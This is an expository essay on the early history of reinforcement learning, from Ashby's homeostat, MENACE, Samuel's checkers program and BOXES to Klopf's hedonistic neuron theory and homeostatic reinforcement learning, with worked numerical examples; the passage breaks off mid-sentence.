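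The two designs differ most in where the evaluation comes from. Turing's machine has no standard of its own, so two teachers with opposite aims could train identical machines to do opposite things. The homeostat has built-in limits, so it can adapt without anyone evaluating it. But somebody chose those limits, and Ashby showed how easily the goal can change.

Suppose a system of this kind keeps its input between 0 and 10, and the input equals 5a − 20, where a is some outside quantity. The system will then keep a between 4 and 6. If an engineer changes the formula to 5a + 5, the same system will keep a between −1 and 1. The engineer can therefore set the system's goal by changing how its sensor converts a into the input. For animals, Ashby's explanation was natural selection, which would favour individuals whose behaviour began to change before an essential variable reached its fatal limit.

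Neither machine uses a reward in the modern sense of a single number to add up over time. Turing's signals have no degrees, so his machine cannot register that one success was better than another. A late signal can affect several earlier choices, but the machine does not sum anything. Each of the homeostat's four variables is either within its limit or past it, and three well-centred magnets cannot compensate for one that has passed its limit. The homeostat therefore needs no rate of exchange between the variables, but it also has no basis for preferring one acceptable setting to another.

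The homeostat can detect when it has reached its goal, in the limited sense that its switches stop when the magnets are within their limits. Turing's machine has no such test, so without a signal from the teacher its entries would remain tentative even if the robot walked through the door a hundred times.

Barto and Sutton concluded in 1981 that the homeostat can solve only error-correction problems. They compared it to a thermostat that may be wired to the furnace backwards, with a second mechanism that tries both connections and can stop as soon as one works. The homeostat's rule is to do nothing if the result is acceptable and otherwise to try any other setting, which they called the simplest possible method for this kind of problem. Tuning an engine for the greatest fuel efficiency, by contrast, is an extremum search, meaning a search for a maximum or minimum.

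They added that all the homeostat's activity ceases once it reaches the desired state. The switches do stop, but the magnets still push back when something disturbs them. Even so, the homeostat does not look for better settings on its own once it has found one that works. Someone could make it do so by narrowing its limits after each success, but that person would then be directing the search for the best setting. If the limits became too narrow for any setting to satisfy, the switches would never stop.

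The homeostat stops searching when nothing is wrong, which makes it a poor model of an animal if animals keep searching. Ashby argued that living organisms that adapt by trial and error must be ultrastable, but his definition of trial and error assumes that they make trials only when "dissatisfied" or "irritated" in some way. Klopf later rejected the idea that animals mainly seek a steady state. Rats that will work for a chance to explore challenge Ashby's assumption, since it is not obvious which of their essential variables was out of bounds. He could have answered that exploring relieves some irritation not yet identified, but that answer would face Postman's charge of circularity.

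## Learning from a late result: matchboxes, checkers and a balanced pole

Turing's pleasure signal made every tentative choice permanent at once, whether or not it had helped. This did little harm in a corridor of three cells, but a chess program makes dozens of moves before it wins or loses, and before each move it makes many smaller decisions about which continuations to examine. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked how a machine that has won should divide the credit among those decisions. He called this the credit assignment problem. It includes the problem of delay, which Barto describes as giving credit or blame to the actions in a sequence when the reward comes only later or at the end.

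### Credit for a million decisions

The simplest way to assign credit is to share it equally among the decisions. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions, each receiving a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work only if the decisions contributed to the result more or less independently. Good decisions would then turn up more often in successful runs than bad ones, and many small adjustments would add up. But moves in a game are seldom independent. Giving up a bishop may win the game if the right attack follows and lose it otherwise, so the sacrifice has no fixed value. Minsky also expected that if the adjustments were small enough to be safe, learning would take an enormous amount of time.

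An experiment by Richard Friedberg in the late 1950s had already gone wrong in this way. His system wrote 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. It started with random instructions, ran the whole program and checked whether it did the assigned job, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After a success, each instruction became more likely to appear in the same place again. The system solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have.

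Learning can be slower than random search if it limits the search to small changes. Friedberg's system changed one instruction at a time, although a single change rarely turns a useless program into a working one. Minsky mostly blamed credit assignment, because instructions work in groups and rewarding them individually makes little sense. Later modifications improved the system until it was only slightly worse than chance, and Minsky suspected that they had merely made the search more random.

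Allen Newell, who worked on chess programs, doubted that "win, lose or draw" gave a machine enough information to learn from in the time available. He proposed breaking the game into goals and subgoals, each with its own test of success. The same remedy shortened the search in the ten-cell corridor, and it has the same drawback, since someone has to supply the tests.

Minsky agreed with Newell but also described a way for a machine to supply some of the tests itself. A second device would learn which situations usually came just before a reward, and would then issue its own reward whenever such a situation arose. Psychologists already knew this principle as secondary reinforcement. Minsky saw that such a machine might eventually do without its trainer, and that its values might drift until they no longer served any useful purpose.

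### Beads in matchboxes

A machine can learn a short game without subgoals or a second device. Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh and former wartime codebreaker, built a matchbox machine that learned noughts and crosses from only the final result of each game. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes the machine and a computer program based on it.

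MENACE always moves first. Each matchbox has a drawing of one position that the opening player can face, with rotations and reflections of the same position sharing a box. Michie counted 287 such positions, though Gardner (1991), in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine*, mentions three hundred boxes and Chalkdust's *Menace* has 304. Each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each square where MENACE could play. To find the machine's move, the operator takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The beads run to the front, and the first to reach a V-shaped partition determines the move.

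At the end of the game, the operator adjusts the beads in every box used. After a win, the operator adds three extra beads of the colour that box had produced. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead of that colour, and after a defeat, the operator removes the bead the box had produced.

These bead adjustments are the same for every box, but their effects differ. Michie started with four beads of each colour in the box for MENACE's first move, three of each in the boxes for its second, two for its third and one for its fourth. Suppose MENACE opens in a corner and then has four, five and three distinct moves to choose from on its next three turns. The table shows the chance that it would make the same move again in each position.

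| Move | Beads of the chosen colour | Chance before | After a win | After a draw | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 12 | 33% | 47% | 38% | 27% |
| 2 | 3 of 12 | 25% | 40% | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 38% | 27% | 11% |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 67% | 50% | 0% |

A single defeat permanently rules out the last move but makes the opening only a little less likely. Michie reasoned that more recent choices are probably more responsible for the outcome, which he thought agreed with common sense and animal experiments. The rule works well in this example because the fourth move let the opponent win immediately, whereas the corner opening may have been sound.

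The rule is less fair if the decisive mistake came at the second move and nothing could have saved the game afterwards, because the fourth move still loses its only bead. But the box for the second move also loses a bead each time the same mistake leads to a defeat, so blame reaches the mistake after a few games. MENACE has no way to identify which move lost a particular game, but the beads in its boxes record how each move has done over many games.

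Michie played MENACE's first tournament, of about 220 games, and plotted the result as a line that rose three levels for each of the machine's wins, rose one for a draw and fell one for a defeat. After a while he switched to unusual replies. These beat the machine at first, but it soon stopped losing to them too. Turing's machine could not have recovered in this way because its entries were permanent.

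The tournament is good evidence that a machine can learn from a late grade alone in a game with at most four real choices a side. It shows less about how fast such a machine learns, because a skilled opponent steers the game into a small part of its possible positions, so only some of the boxes need training. Michie found it far harder for a machine to learn against random play, which leads to positions of every kind.

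He tested this with a program for the Pegasus 2 computer, which played about a game a second. The program stored odds instead of beads. If a move with a probability of 2/5 led to a win, and the multiplier for that stage of the game was 2, its odds went from 2:3 to 4:3 and its probability to 4/7. Neither of two runs against a random opponent ended in faultless play. Michie blamed the large multipliers, which changed the odds too much on too little evidence, and later games never entirely corrected them. When both sides were learning, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games.

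The program also brought out a problem with the payments themselves. A draw is a good result for a player who usually loses and a poor one for a player who usually wins, but MENACE paid one bead for it in either case. Michie therefore changed the program to compare each outcome with a running average of past ones. He gave a win the value 1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1. If v is the value of the latest outcome, μ the average so far and M the multiplier for the stage of the game, the odds of each move are now multiplied by

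M^(v − μ)

With M = 2, a draw multiplies the odds by about 1.41 when the average is −0.5 but by about 0.71 when the average is 0.5, so the same result rewards a weak player and punishes a strong one. This eases the difficulty, described earlier, that a grade by itself doesn't show whether anything better is available. Comparing the grade with the average at least shows whether the result was better than usual.

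### A formula that learns from its own later scores

MENACE needs a box for every position, so Michie's method works only if the positions are few enough to list. Checkers has far too many, so Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, used a formula to judge them. As Barto explains, this "scoring polynomial" combined features of the board into a single score. It could score positions that the program had never encountered.

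The program chose its moves by looking ahead. It scored the positions a few moves away and worked backward, assuming that it would pick the highest score on its own turns and its opponent would pick the lowest. This gave the current position a second score, which Samuel called its backed-up score.

Suppose the formula gives 10 points for each extra piece and 2 points for each extra available move. The pieces are equal and the program has three more available moves than its opponent, so the direct score is 6. The program considers two moves. After the first, the opponent can reply to reach a score of 14 or −4. After the second, it can reach 8 or 2. The opponent would choose the lower score in each case, −4 or 2, so the program makes the second move. The backed-up score is therefore 2, which means the direct score of 6 was too high.

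Samuel's program learned from this difference, which he called Delta. Here Delta is 2 − 6 = −4. Having more moves available had raised the direct score, so a negative Delta is evidence that the formula gives too much weight to available moves. For each feature, the program kept a running average, over many cases, of how well the feature's sign agreed with Delta's, and it used these averages to set the weights. At first each new case moved the average 1/16 of the way towards the new result. The fraction then shrank in stages to 1/256, which kept the average from swinging wildly in the early games.

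Samuel's checkers program was a substantial advance on MENACE because it could learn from every move without waiting for the game to end. Sutton later called it the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method. The program compared a position's score with the scores of positions that could follow, just as the corridor learner checks the value of one cell against the next. Richard Bellman was similarly working backward from later values in dynamic programming, a method for problems whose rules and probabilities are fully known.

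But earlier and later scores can agree without either having anything to do with winning. A formula that gave every position a score of zero would agree with itself perfectly. In the corridor, the reward of 10 at the door rules this out, because the value of C must match that reward. Samuel used piece advantage, which is how far one side is ahead in pieces, for the same purpose. He fixed its weight in the formula and let the program adjust the rest.

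Piece advantage is closely related to winning at checkers, though a player who is ahead in pieces can still lose. Samuel's own knowledge of the game therefore gave the program its direction. It also gave some protection against the drift that Minsky feared, because the program could change how it scored other features but always counted extra pieces as good.

Samuel's program improved by playing against itself. In 1961 Minsky judged that it matched average human ability and considered it the outstanding game-playing program of its day. This modest level of play owed much to Samuel's skill as a designer. He had chosen the features and the look-ahead procedure, and the program learned mainly how much weight to give each feature.

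### How long the pole stays up

Michie's next well-known learner, BOXES, which he and R. A. Chambers described in 1968, dealt with a task that had no opponent and no natural end. A pole is hinged to a cart on a short track, and the program keeps the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. The only feedback is a failure signal when the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track.

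Four quantities describe the situation at any moment: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the angle's rate of change. All four vary continuously, so there are infinitely many situations. Michie and Chambers cut each quantity into a few ranges and treated every combination of ranges as one box. A division that became common in later work has three ranges for the cart's position, three for its velocity, six for the pole's angle and three for the angle's rate of change, which gives 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 boxes. Selfridge and his colleagues used that number for the same task in 1985.

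With two possible pushes in each box, 162 boxes allow about 6 × 10⁴⁸ policies. Ashby's method of trying whole settings until one worked would be hopeless. BOXES instead recorded, separately for each box, how long the pole had stayed up after each of the two pushes.

Suppose the system enters a certain box 3 seconds into a run and again at 8 seconds, pushes left both times, and fails at 12 seconds. The run lasted 9 seconds after the first push and 4 after the second, an average of 6.5. If the average for pushing right in that box is 5 seconds, the program will keep pushing left there. The same failure updates the figures for every box the system passed through, and a push made just before the fall gets a shorter time than one made early in a long run.

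Like Ashby's homeostat, BOXES has fixed limits, and only crossing one counts as failure. The homeostat would respond the same way to a failure after two minutes as to one after two seconds. BOXES records how long the pole stayed up, which turns the task from error correction into extremum search. No point in a run counts as success, because the pole might always stay up longer.

The records are also close to what is now called return. If each second with the pole upright earned a reward of 1, without discounting, the return would be the time until failure. BOXES therefore estimated a return for each action in each situation, although it received only a failure signal.

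The estimates could be misleading because how long the pole stays up after a left push in one box depends on what the program does in every later box, and those choices change as it learns. A push may have a poor record only because the program used to make mistakes later in the run. Michie and Chambers dealt with this by giving older runs less weight. With practice, BOXES kept the pole up for longer.

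The designers of BOXES did not have to know how to balance the pole. Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith had set a similar task in 1964, but their learner copied a teacher who could already do it. BOXES needed only a device that could detect a fallen pole. Whoever chose the ranges did give it some help, because BOXES applies the same push in every situation within a box. If a box contained situations that required opposite pushes, more experience would not fix the problem. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson compared their own learner with BOXES on the same problem in 1983.

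### From rewards to corrections

Even after these results, reinforcement learning stayed on the margin of AI until relatively recently, in Barto's judgement. Gams (2025), in *2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award*, still treated the prize given to Barto and Sutton as a sign that the field had moved from the periphery to the centre.

Part of the explanation is that researchers who began with rewards turned to other problems. The network that Farley and Clark simulated in 1954 learned from reward. Near the end of their paper, they wrote that they hoped such systems could be made to classify patterns and to generalize, meaning to respond suitably to new patterns. Their next paper, in 1955, dealt entirely with those two abilities.

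A network that classifies patterns can learn from corrections, because a person can label the examples in advance. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned this way, as did the ADALINE (originally short for "adaptive linear neuron"), which Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced in 1960.

The ADALINE multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. During training, it compares this sum with the desired output and changes the weights in proportion to the error. For example, suppose both inputs are 1 and the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, so the output is 0.6. If the desired output is 1, the error is 0.4, and adding a quarter of the error to each weight raises the output to 0.8. The sign of the error shows that the output should increase, without testing whether an output of 0.5 or 0.7 would be better.

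Widrow and Hoff nevertheless compared the process to a boss looking for a better worker by "trial and error experimentation". Barto takes this as evidence that researchers thought they were studying trial-and-error learning when they were studying error correction. The two are easy to confuse because "error" means an attempt that turned out badly in trial-and-error learning, but the distance from a known answer in the ADALINE.

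This confusion would explain why people did not notice that a subject had disappeared. It explains Farley and Clark's change of direction less well, because they said plainly what interested them. Pattern recognition was useful in its own right, and a researcher who has labelled examples has good reason to use them. Each explanation is probably right for some people.

Interest in learning also declined across AI. Early researchers had hoped that networks of simple units would organize themselves into something intelligent. According to Barto and Sutton, these networks did not produce very interesting behaviour, and most researchers moved to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge explicitly and reasons with it. They quote Nils Nilsson, who argued in 1974 that it did not matter whether a brain's components were neurons, relays or vacuum tubes, provided they could perform simple logical operations.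 This view gave researchers little reason to ask what a single unit might learn from reward. Trial and error became known as a "weak method", one that applies to almost any problem but uses no special knowledge of it.

Minsky discussed learning by small statistical adjustments at length in 1961, but he had doubts about it. He thought a more intelligent machine would more often learn something definite from a single experience, such as that a hypothesis was false. He expected gradual learning to survive in AI programs mainly because nothing better was available. His doubts are understandable given Friedberg's results, but Samuel's program was already evidence that small adjustments could achieve a lot if the machine received useful feedback at every move.

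### Work that kept to evaluation

Minsky had built one of the earliest learning machines of this kind. His 1954 doctoral dissertation at Princeton described a network that learned from reward. Its analog components, which he called SNARCs (Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators), were meant to resemble the modifiable connections between neurons.

In the early 1960s, the Soviet mathematician and physicist M. L. Tsetlin studied much simpler learners, which became known as learning automata. A typical problem is choosing between slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. One of Tsetlin's designs needs only a counter. The automaton keeps playing the same machine, adding 1 to the counter after a win, up to some maximum, and subtracting 1 after a loss. If it loses when the counter is already at 1, it switches to the other machine.

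Suppose one slot machine pays out six times in ten and another three times in ten. An automaton whose counter goes up to five will make about 93% of its plays on the better machine in the long run. It does much worse with the pair described earlier, which pay out two times in ten and one time in ten. The automaton doesn't record how often each machine has paid, and losses keep emptying its counter on both, so even with an unlimited counter it would make only about 57% of its plays on the better one.

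Engineers went on to develop the mathematical theory of learning automata, but the automata covered only part of what Thorndike had described, because they select an action without connecting it to a situation. In the corridor, an automaton could learn to prefer "forward" in general, but not to go forward in A and back in B.

Widrow returned to rewards in 1973, when he, Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra changed the ADALINE's rule so that it could learn from success and failure. They showed that it could learn to play blackjack. After a win, the program treated its own decisions as the correct answers and trained itself on them. After a loss, it trained itself on the opposite decisions. The player in this version of blackjack either takes another card or stops, so every decision has exactly one opposite.

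They called this "learning with a critic", as opposed to "learning with a teacher". The method turns a grade into a makeshift correction, so it has the same trouble with unreliable feedback as the player who switched slot machines after every loss. Feedback in blackjack is unreliable because even a good player loses many hands.

Barto calls this work an isolated foray, and Widrow remained far better known for learning from corrections. A year earlier, Harry Klopf had published his theory of neurons that seek pleasure. Sutton recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that Klopf had complained that machine learning had lost the idea of a learning agent and become pattern recognition.

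## Klopf's theory that neurons seek pleasure

Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, treated the single neuron as a learning agent. He proposed that every neuron works to get as much excitation and as little inhibition as it can, and that the behaviour of the whole animal follows from this. Thorndike had already guessed that neurons keep the connections that favour their own life processes, but Klopf added a rule for how the connections change.

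A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. At rest, the inside of the cell is electrically negative compared with the outside. Signals at excitatory synapses reduce this difference (depolarization), which brings the cell closer to firing, and signals at inhibitory synapses increase it (hyperpolarization).

### From societies to neurons

Klopf began by comparing brains with societies. Both consist of a great many elements that exchange messages, and both spread their knowledge over many elements, so they keep working as individual elements die. Both can also recover lost functions after severe damage, such as a head wound or the bombing of a city. He thought that people at least partly understand societies, and that this understanding might help to explain brains. His argument has six steps:

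1. Nervous systems are equivalent to social systems.
2. A neuron is equivalent to a person.
3. A person is a hedonist, someone who pursues pleasure and avoids pain.
4. Therefore a neuron is a hedonist.
5. For a neuron, depolarization is pleasure.
6. For a neuron, hyperpolarization is pain.

He called two systems "equivalent" if they adapt and process information in essentially similar ways. He described the comparison as tenuous and his reasoning as less than rigorous, so the steps are better read as the origin of a hypothesis than as a proof. He wrote that he would not have pursued the comparison so far without support from experiments.

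The resemblance in the first step is real but loose. A telephone network also has many connected elements and can route calls around damage, but we can infer little from this about how brains learn.

He had better arguments for the second step. Genes seem unable to hold a detailed wiring plan for the trillion neurons he assumed, so each cell probably forms many of its connections in response to local conditions. Brains also seem to have evolved by adding layers without suddenly reorganizing the older parts, which is easier if each element can adjust to new neighbours. These are good reasons to expect a learning rule that works within each cell, but not any particular rule. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed one that is just as local but involves no pleasure or pain: a synapse grows stronger when it repeatedly helps to make a neuron fire.

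The third step relies on Aristotle's remark that all actions aim at happiness. But Aristotle did not equate happiness with pleasure, and he dismissed a life devoted to enjoyment as fit for cattle. To explain altruism, Klopf suggested that, except in anger or fear, a primitive part of the brain cannot distinguish oneself from others, so another person's injury registers as one's own. As evidence, he pointed out that a bomber pilot can kill people he could hardly bear to kill face to face. This is weak evidence for hedonism, because someone who cared about other people for their own sake might also find it harder to harm those he could see.

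Even if people are hedonists, the fourth step follows only if neurons resemble people in that respect. People pursue pleasure partly by planning and remembering, which a single neuron may be unable to do.

The last two steps assume that pleasure is excitatory and pain inhibitory, which is doubtful because pain can rouse an animal to violent activity. Sixteen years later, in *A neuronal model of classical conditioning*, Klopf (1988) cited evidence that the brain's reward centres appear to use inhibitory chemical signals and its punishment centres excitatory ones. He thought the reward centres might still trigger behaviour if further inhibition elsewhere suppressed the inhibitory signals.

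The biggest gap in the argument comes after the sixth step, between calling the neuron a hedonist and explaining how its synapses change. Klopf filled it with Skinner's operant conditioning, with the neuron in place of the rat. Firing corresponds to pressing the lever, and the excitation that follows corresponds to the food pellet. The comparison with societies doesn't imply this learning rule, so the rule needs separate evidence.

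### The model neuron

In the model, a neuron has n synapses. Signals arrive at synapse i with frequency fᵢ, and the synapse has a weight wᵢ, which is positive if it is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold θ:

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ ≥ θ

The threshold varies with the time since the neuron last fired, because a neuron cannot fire again for a brief period after firing, and then fires less readily.

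The quantity to be maximized is the amount of depolarization minus the amount of hyperpolarization over some interval. If v is the voltage across the cell's membrane and vᵣ its resting value, this quantity is

μ = ∫ (v − vᵣ) dt

For example, 0.2 seconds at 10 millivolts above rest, followed by 0.1 seconds at 5 millivolts below, gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 millivolt-seconds. Klopf called the condition in which such a variable is at its maximum heterostasis, and a system that seeks this condition a heterostat. He did not expect neurons to reach the maximum. By "seek" he meant moving towards a state through feedback, as a thermostat seeks a temperature, so the word does not imply that a neuron wants anything.

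He noticed that a neuron could increase μ without learning anything. It could reduce all its inhibitory weights to zero and raise its excitatory weights to their upper limits. Every input would then be as pleasant as possible, but the neuron would have learned nothing about when to fire. He ruled this out by specifying how the weights may change, so the theory depends more on its rules than on the maximum. There are three rules:

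1. When a neuron fires, all the synapses that were active in the build-up to the firing become eligible for change.
2. If depolarization follows within a limited time, the eligible excitatory synapses grow stronger.
3. If hyperpolarization follows within that time, the eligible inhibitory synapses grow stronger, so their weights become more negative.

The change is roughly proportional to the strength of the depolarization or hyperpolarization. In this version synapses never grow weaker, and a neuron learns not to fire by strengthening inhibition. Klopf thought this one-way growth might explain why nervous systems seem to become less adaptable with age. He also listed eleven variants in which weights could shrink or only some synapses could change.

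Eligibility marks the synapses that caused a neuron to fire, because they may be silent by the time the consequence of the firing arrives. Turing's tentative entries served a similar purpose, but eligibility expires after a few seconds.

Klopf based the timing in his theory on Pavlovian conditioning. An animal learns the connection between a signal and food best if the signal comes about 400 milliseconds before the food. It learns nothing if the two arrive together or if the gap is longer than a few seconds. He supposed that similar intervals apply to a single neuron, although the timing in whole animals could instead come from circuits of many neurons.

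Klopf also added a mechanism he called zerosetting. A synapse that was active before the neuron fired does not change if it also helps deliver the consequence. Without zerosetting, a repeated input would reward itself, because each burst of excitation would strengthen the synapses that had carried the previous burst. Behaviour could then become established regardless of its results. Thorndike had raised the same objection to the idea that repetition alone explains learning. With zerosetting, the reward for one set of synapses has to come from another set, whereas under Hebb's rule repetition is enough.

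### One firing and its consequence

Barto and Sutton noted that Klopf did not give a complete formal specification of his neuron, so a worked example has to choose some of the numbers. Suppose that the threshold is 0.65, that each active input has a frequency of 1, and that an eligible weight changes by 0.2 times the net excitation or inhibition that follows. The neuron has three synapses:

| Synapse | Weight | Active before the firing | Active 400 ms later |
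|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | yes | no |
| B | −0.2 | yes | no |
| C | +0.5 | no | yes |

The inputs at A and B add up to 0.7, so the neuron fires, and both synapses become eligible. After 400 milliseconds, C delivers an excitation of 0.5, which is too little to make the neuron fire again but enough to act as a reward. By the second rule, A rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to 1.0. B stays the same because it is inhibitory, and C stays the same because it was inactive before the firing and so never became eligible. The next time A and B are active together, their sum is 0.8, which exceeds the neuron's threshold by more than before.

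Now suppose that C is inhibitory, with a weight of −0.5. By the third rule, B changes from −0.2 to −0.3 while A stays at 0.9. The sum for A and B falls to 0.6, just below the threshold, so the neuron no longer fires in response to this input. B then stops changing, because only firing makes synapses eligible.

Klopf used this effect to explain habituation, in which an animal stops responding to a repeated stimulus that has no consequences. The animal often responds again if the stimulus changes slightly. In the example, a slightly different stimulus that did not activate B would produce a sum of 0.9, and the neuron would fire. Reward has no such stopping point, because A keeps growing as long as C follows. Klopf thought this was why animals extend a rewarded response to similar stimuli, since a strong enough response no longer needs every part of the original stimulus.

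Zerosetting matters if A, rather than C, is active after 400 milliseconds. A would then deliver an excitation of 0.9 and, without zerosetting, would gain 0.18 just because the same input had come twice.

In this model, any input can act as a reward or a punishment for an earlier firing, which the Amherst researchers called generalized reinforcement. Learning therefore also changes what counts as a reward. Once A has risen from 0.9 to 1.0, its signal is a larger reward for any firing shortly before it. Barto and Sutton thought this might be how a neutral stimulus becomes rewarding, but said they did not yet understand it well enough to analyse it thoroughly.

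Klopf's model evaluates each firing by the excitation and inhibition that reach the neuron over the next few seconds. It combines them into a single number, so excitation can make up for inhibition. But the neuron has no estimate of what it will receive in the longer run, and no signal that it has reached its maximum.

The rules do not guarantee that the neuron will reach its goal either. Klopf wrote that a synapse's effectiveness "encodes a causal relation", but it records only the order of events. If C is active every 400 milliseconds whether or not the neuron fires, A still grows. A neuron that receives 0.5 after firing also learns to fire, even if it would have received 0.9 by staying silent. Barto and Sutton later found that models of this kind became unstable when their inputs did not depend on their outputs.

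### The experiments Klopf relied on

Klopf tested the idea against experiments in which researchers had passed weak electric currents through the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. In 1964 Bindman, Lippold and Redfearn reported that a positive current from a fine electrode made nearby neurons in rats fire more often. If the current lasted at least five to ten minutes, the effect continued for up to five hours after it stopped. A negative current caused a lasting decrease in firing. Klopf proposed that the positive current had rewarded each firing and the negative current had punished it.

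This shows that depolarization can have lasting effects, but not that neurons treat it as a reward for firing. The current flowed whether or not a neuron fired, so firing did not cause it. Hebb's rule can also explain the increase, because a current that makes neurons easier to fire lets their excitatory synapses trigger firing more often.

A second line of evidence came from epilepsy. If researchers damage a patch of cortex by freezing it, abnormal activity can develop at the matching point in the other half of the brain. In rabbits, this second patch becomes independent after about a week and stays abnormal even if the researchers remove the first. But it never becomes independent if they cut it off from deeper parts of the brain and from distant parts of its own half. Klopf could explain this by zerosetting, since the signals from the first patch could not reward themselves and needed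 other inputs to do it. This result fits his theory better than the current experiments do, although such extensive cutting might prevent the change for other reasons.

The most direct test gave a mixed result. Jan Bureš and Olga Burešová reviewed studies of nearly 250 single neurons in rats, in which experimenters applied a current at the neuron just after a sound or touch. About half of the neurons that changed did so as Klopf predicted, and the other half did the opposite. Klopf suggested that the artificial current might have confused the results, because he knew of no such reversed neurons in experiments with more natural stimulation. If they turned out to be real, he said, his theory would need a second kind of neuron that seeks hyperpolarization. But the split would also be about even if the direction of the current had no consistent effect on learning.

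### A maximum instead of a steady state

Klopf also proposed that whole animals are heterostats, whose primary goal is to maximize excitation. This could be true even if his rules for synapses are wrong. Ashby's standard for adaptive behaviour was homeostasis, which means keeping the essential variables within limits. Although Klopf accepted that animals put great effort into homeostasis, he considered it a subgoal, necessary for maximizing excitation but not sufficient.

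Klopf described how this might work in the brain. The hypothalamus and limbic system monitor the body's essential variables. They excite a command centre in the core of the brain when these variables move towards their healthy values, inhibit it when the variables move away, and send no signal when the variables are where they should be. Because the command centre seeks excitation, it keeps the body within its limits.

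Klopf explained curiosity as a result of habituation. The senses also excite the command centre, but repeated stimuli lose their effect, so the animal has to look for new ones. This would also explain why the rats worked for a chance to explore, which had been hard to explain with Ashby's theory.

Homeostasis is not strictly necessary for heterostasis, at least in the short run. Someone who finds a source of excitation unrelated to bodily needs, such as alcohol, may pursue it and neglect the body. According to Barto and Sutton, an animal may directly pursue certain sensations determined by evolution. Maximizing them usually leads to survival and reproduction, but this depends on the environment.

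Klopf thought it plausible that a system will seek whatever goal all its elements seek. This is not always true, because elements with the same goal can get in each other's way. If every driver takes what looks like the fastest road, the result can be a traffic jam that slows everyone down. Klopf later allowed for such conflicts by distinguishing two kinds of system. In an integrated heterostat, which he compared to a perfect democracy, whatever is best for each part is also best for the whole. In a limited heterostat, which he compared to a dictatorship, one part is in control and the others seek their own maximum within the constraints it imposes. He thought the brain was a limited heterostat, and that an animal therefore maximizes the excitation of its command centre rather than of all its neurons.

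Barto and Sutton supported Klopf by arguing that a device that can search for a maximum can also do a thermostat's job. If its reward at temperature T is −(T − 20)², the maximum is at 20 degrees, and an ordinary search will find it, though perhaps less efficiently than a thermostat would. A thermostat can't search for an unknown maximum, because it needs a target set in advance. They concluded that maximizing is logically more fundamental than correcting errors. On this view, keeping some variables constant matters only because it helps to maximize others, which reverses Ashby's position.

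They also warned that this does not settle which kind of behaviour is more fundamental in nature. Many simple organisms move towards higher concentrations of food, which looks like a search for a maximum, but they may do so to keep their food intake within acceptable limits, in which case the search serves homeostasis. Barto and Sutton leaned towards Klopf's view because animals compete for limited resources, and an animal that looks for more may survive in conditions where one that only corrects errors would not. This argument seems good for food when it is scarce, but weaker for body temperature, where too high is as dangerous as too low.

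### Reward as a return to the set point

A later theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, suggests that the two sides may be describing the same behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined reward as movement towards a set point, the value that the body tries to maintain. If D measures how far the body is from its set point, the reward for an action is

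r = D before the action − D after it

If the set point is a body temperature of 37 degrees and D is the squared difference from it, an animal at 35 degrees has a D of 4. Warming to 36 reduces D to 1 and gives a reward of 3. Warming to 37 gives a reward of 1, and warming to 38 gives −1. The same one-degree rise is therefore rewarding when the animal is cold and punishing once it has reached the set point.

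The three rewards add up to 3, which is the starting D of 4 minus the final D of 1. An animal cannot profit by cooling down on purpose to enjoy warming up again, because the loss cancels the gain. If later rewards count for less, it ends up worse off, since the loss comes first. In general, with a discount factor γ below 1, the return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the distance at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the distances after each step. The animal cannot change D₀, so it gets the highest return by keeping the later distances small. It is maximizing a sum of rewards and maintaining a steady state at the same time.

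Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this approach also explains why animals avoid risk and act before a need arises. In the temperature example, D is 1 at 36 degrees, but an even chance of 35 or 37 degrees gives an average D of 2. The animal does better to avoid the risk and stay at 36, although the average temperature is the same.

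Klopf had already suggested that movement towards or away from homeostasis, rather than homeostasis itself, is what rewards or punishes an animal. But he did not require the rewards and punishments to cancel. If an animal received −2 as it grew hungry and +3 when it ate, it could gain by going hungry on purpose, which is impossible under Keramati and Gutkin's definition. His theory also includes curiosity, which has no obvious set point.

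Experiments could therefore settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could test whether an animal's gains and losses cancel when its body leaves a set point and returns, and whether some rewards have no set point. Both theories predict that animals keep their temperature steady, so observing this would not distinguish between them.

### From the hedonistic neuron to a neuron that predicts

Klopf's 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron* gave the theory its best-known name. The theory influenced machine learning mainly through Barto and Sutton, who wrote in 1981 that his approach had very great potential for real progress. They considered it the first theory of learning in neurons to go beyond maximum-seeking methods that are really a form of error correction. But Klopf had credited Minsky, and Farley and Clark, with the first tests of synapses that change according to what happens after a neuron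 fires. His main addition to their work was the idea that a neuron's ordinary inputs could supply the reward.

Some later theorists kept the idea of a pleasure-seeking unit but changed where its reward came from. In 2003 Sebastian Seung proposed a "hedonistic synapse", which randomly either passes a signal on or fails to. If a reward follows, the synapse becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. The reward is a signal sent to the whole network rather than the excitation of the synapse's own neuron.

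By 1988 Klopf had changed his own model substantially. He now used "drive" for the level of a signal in the nervous system and "reinforcer" for a change in that level. Steady excitation therefore no longer acted as a reward. The new rule was

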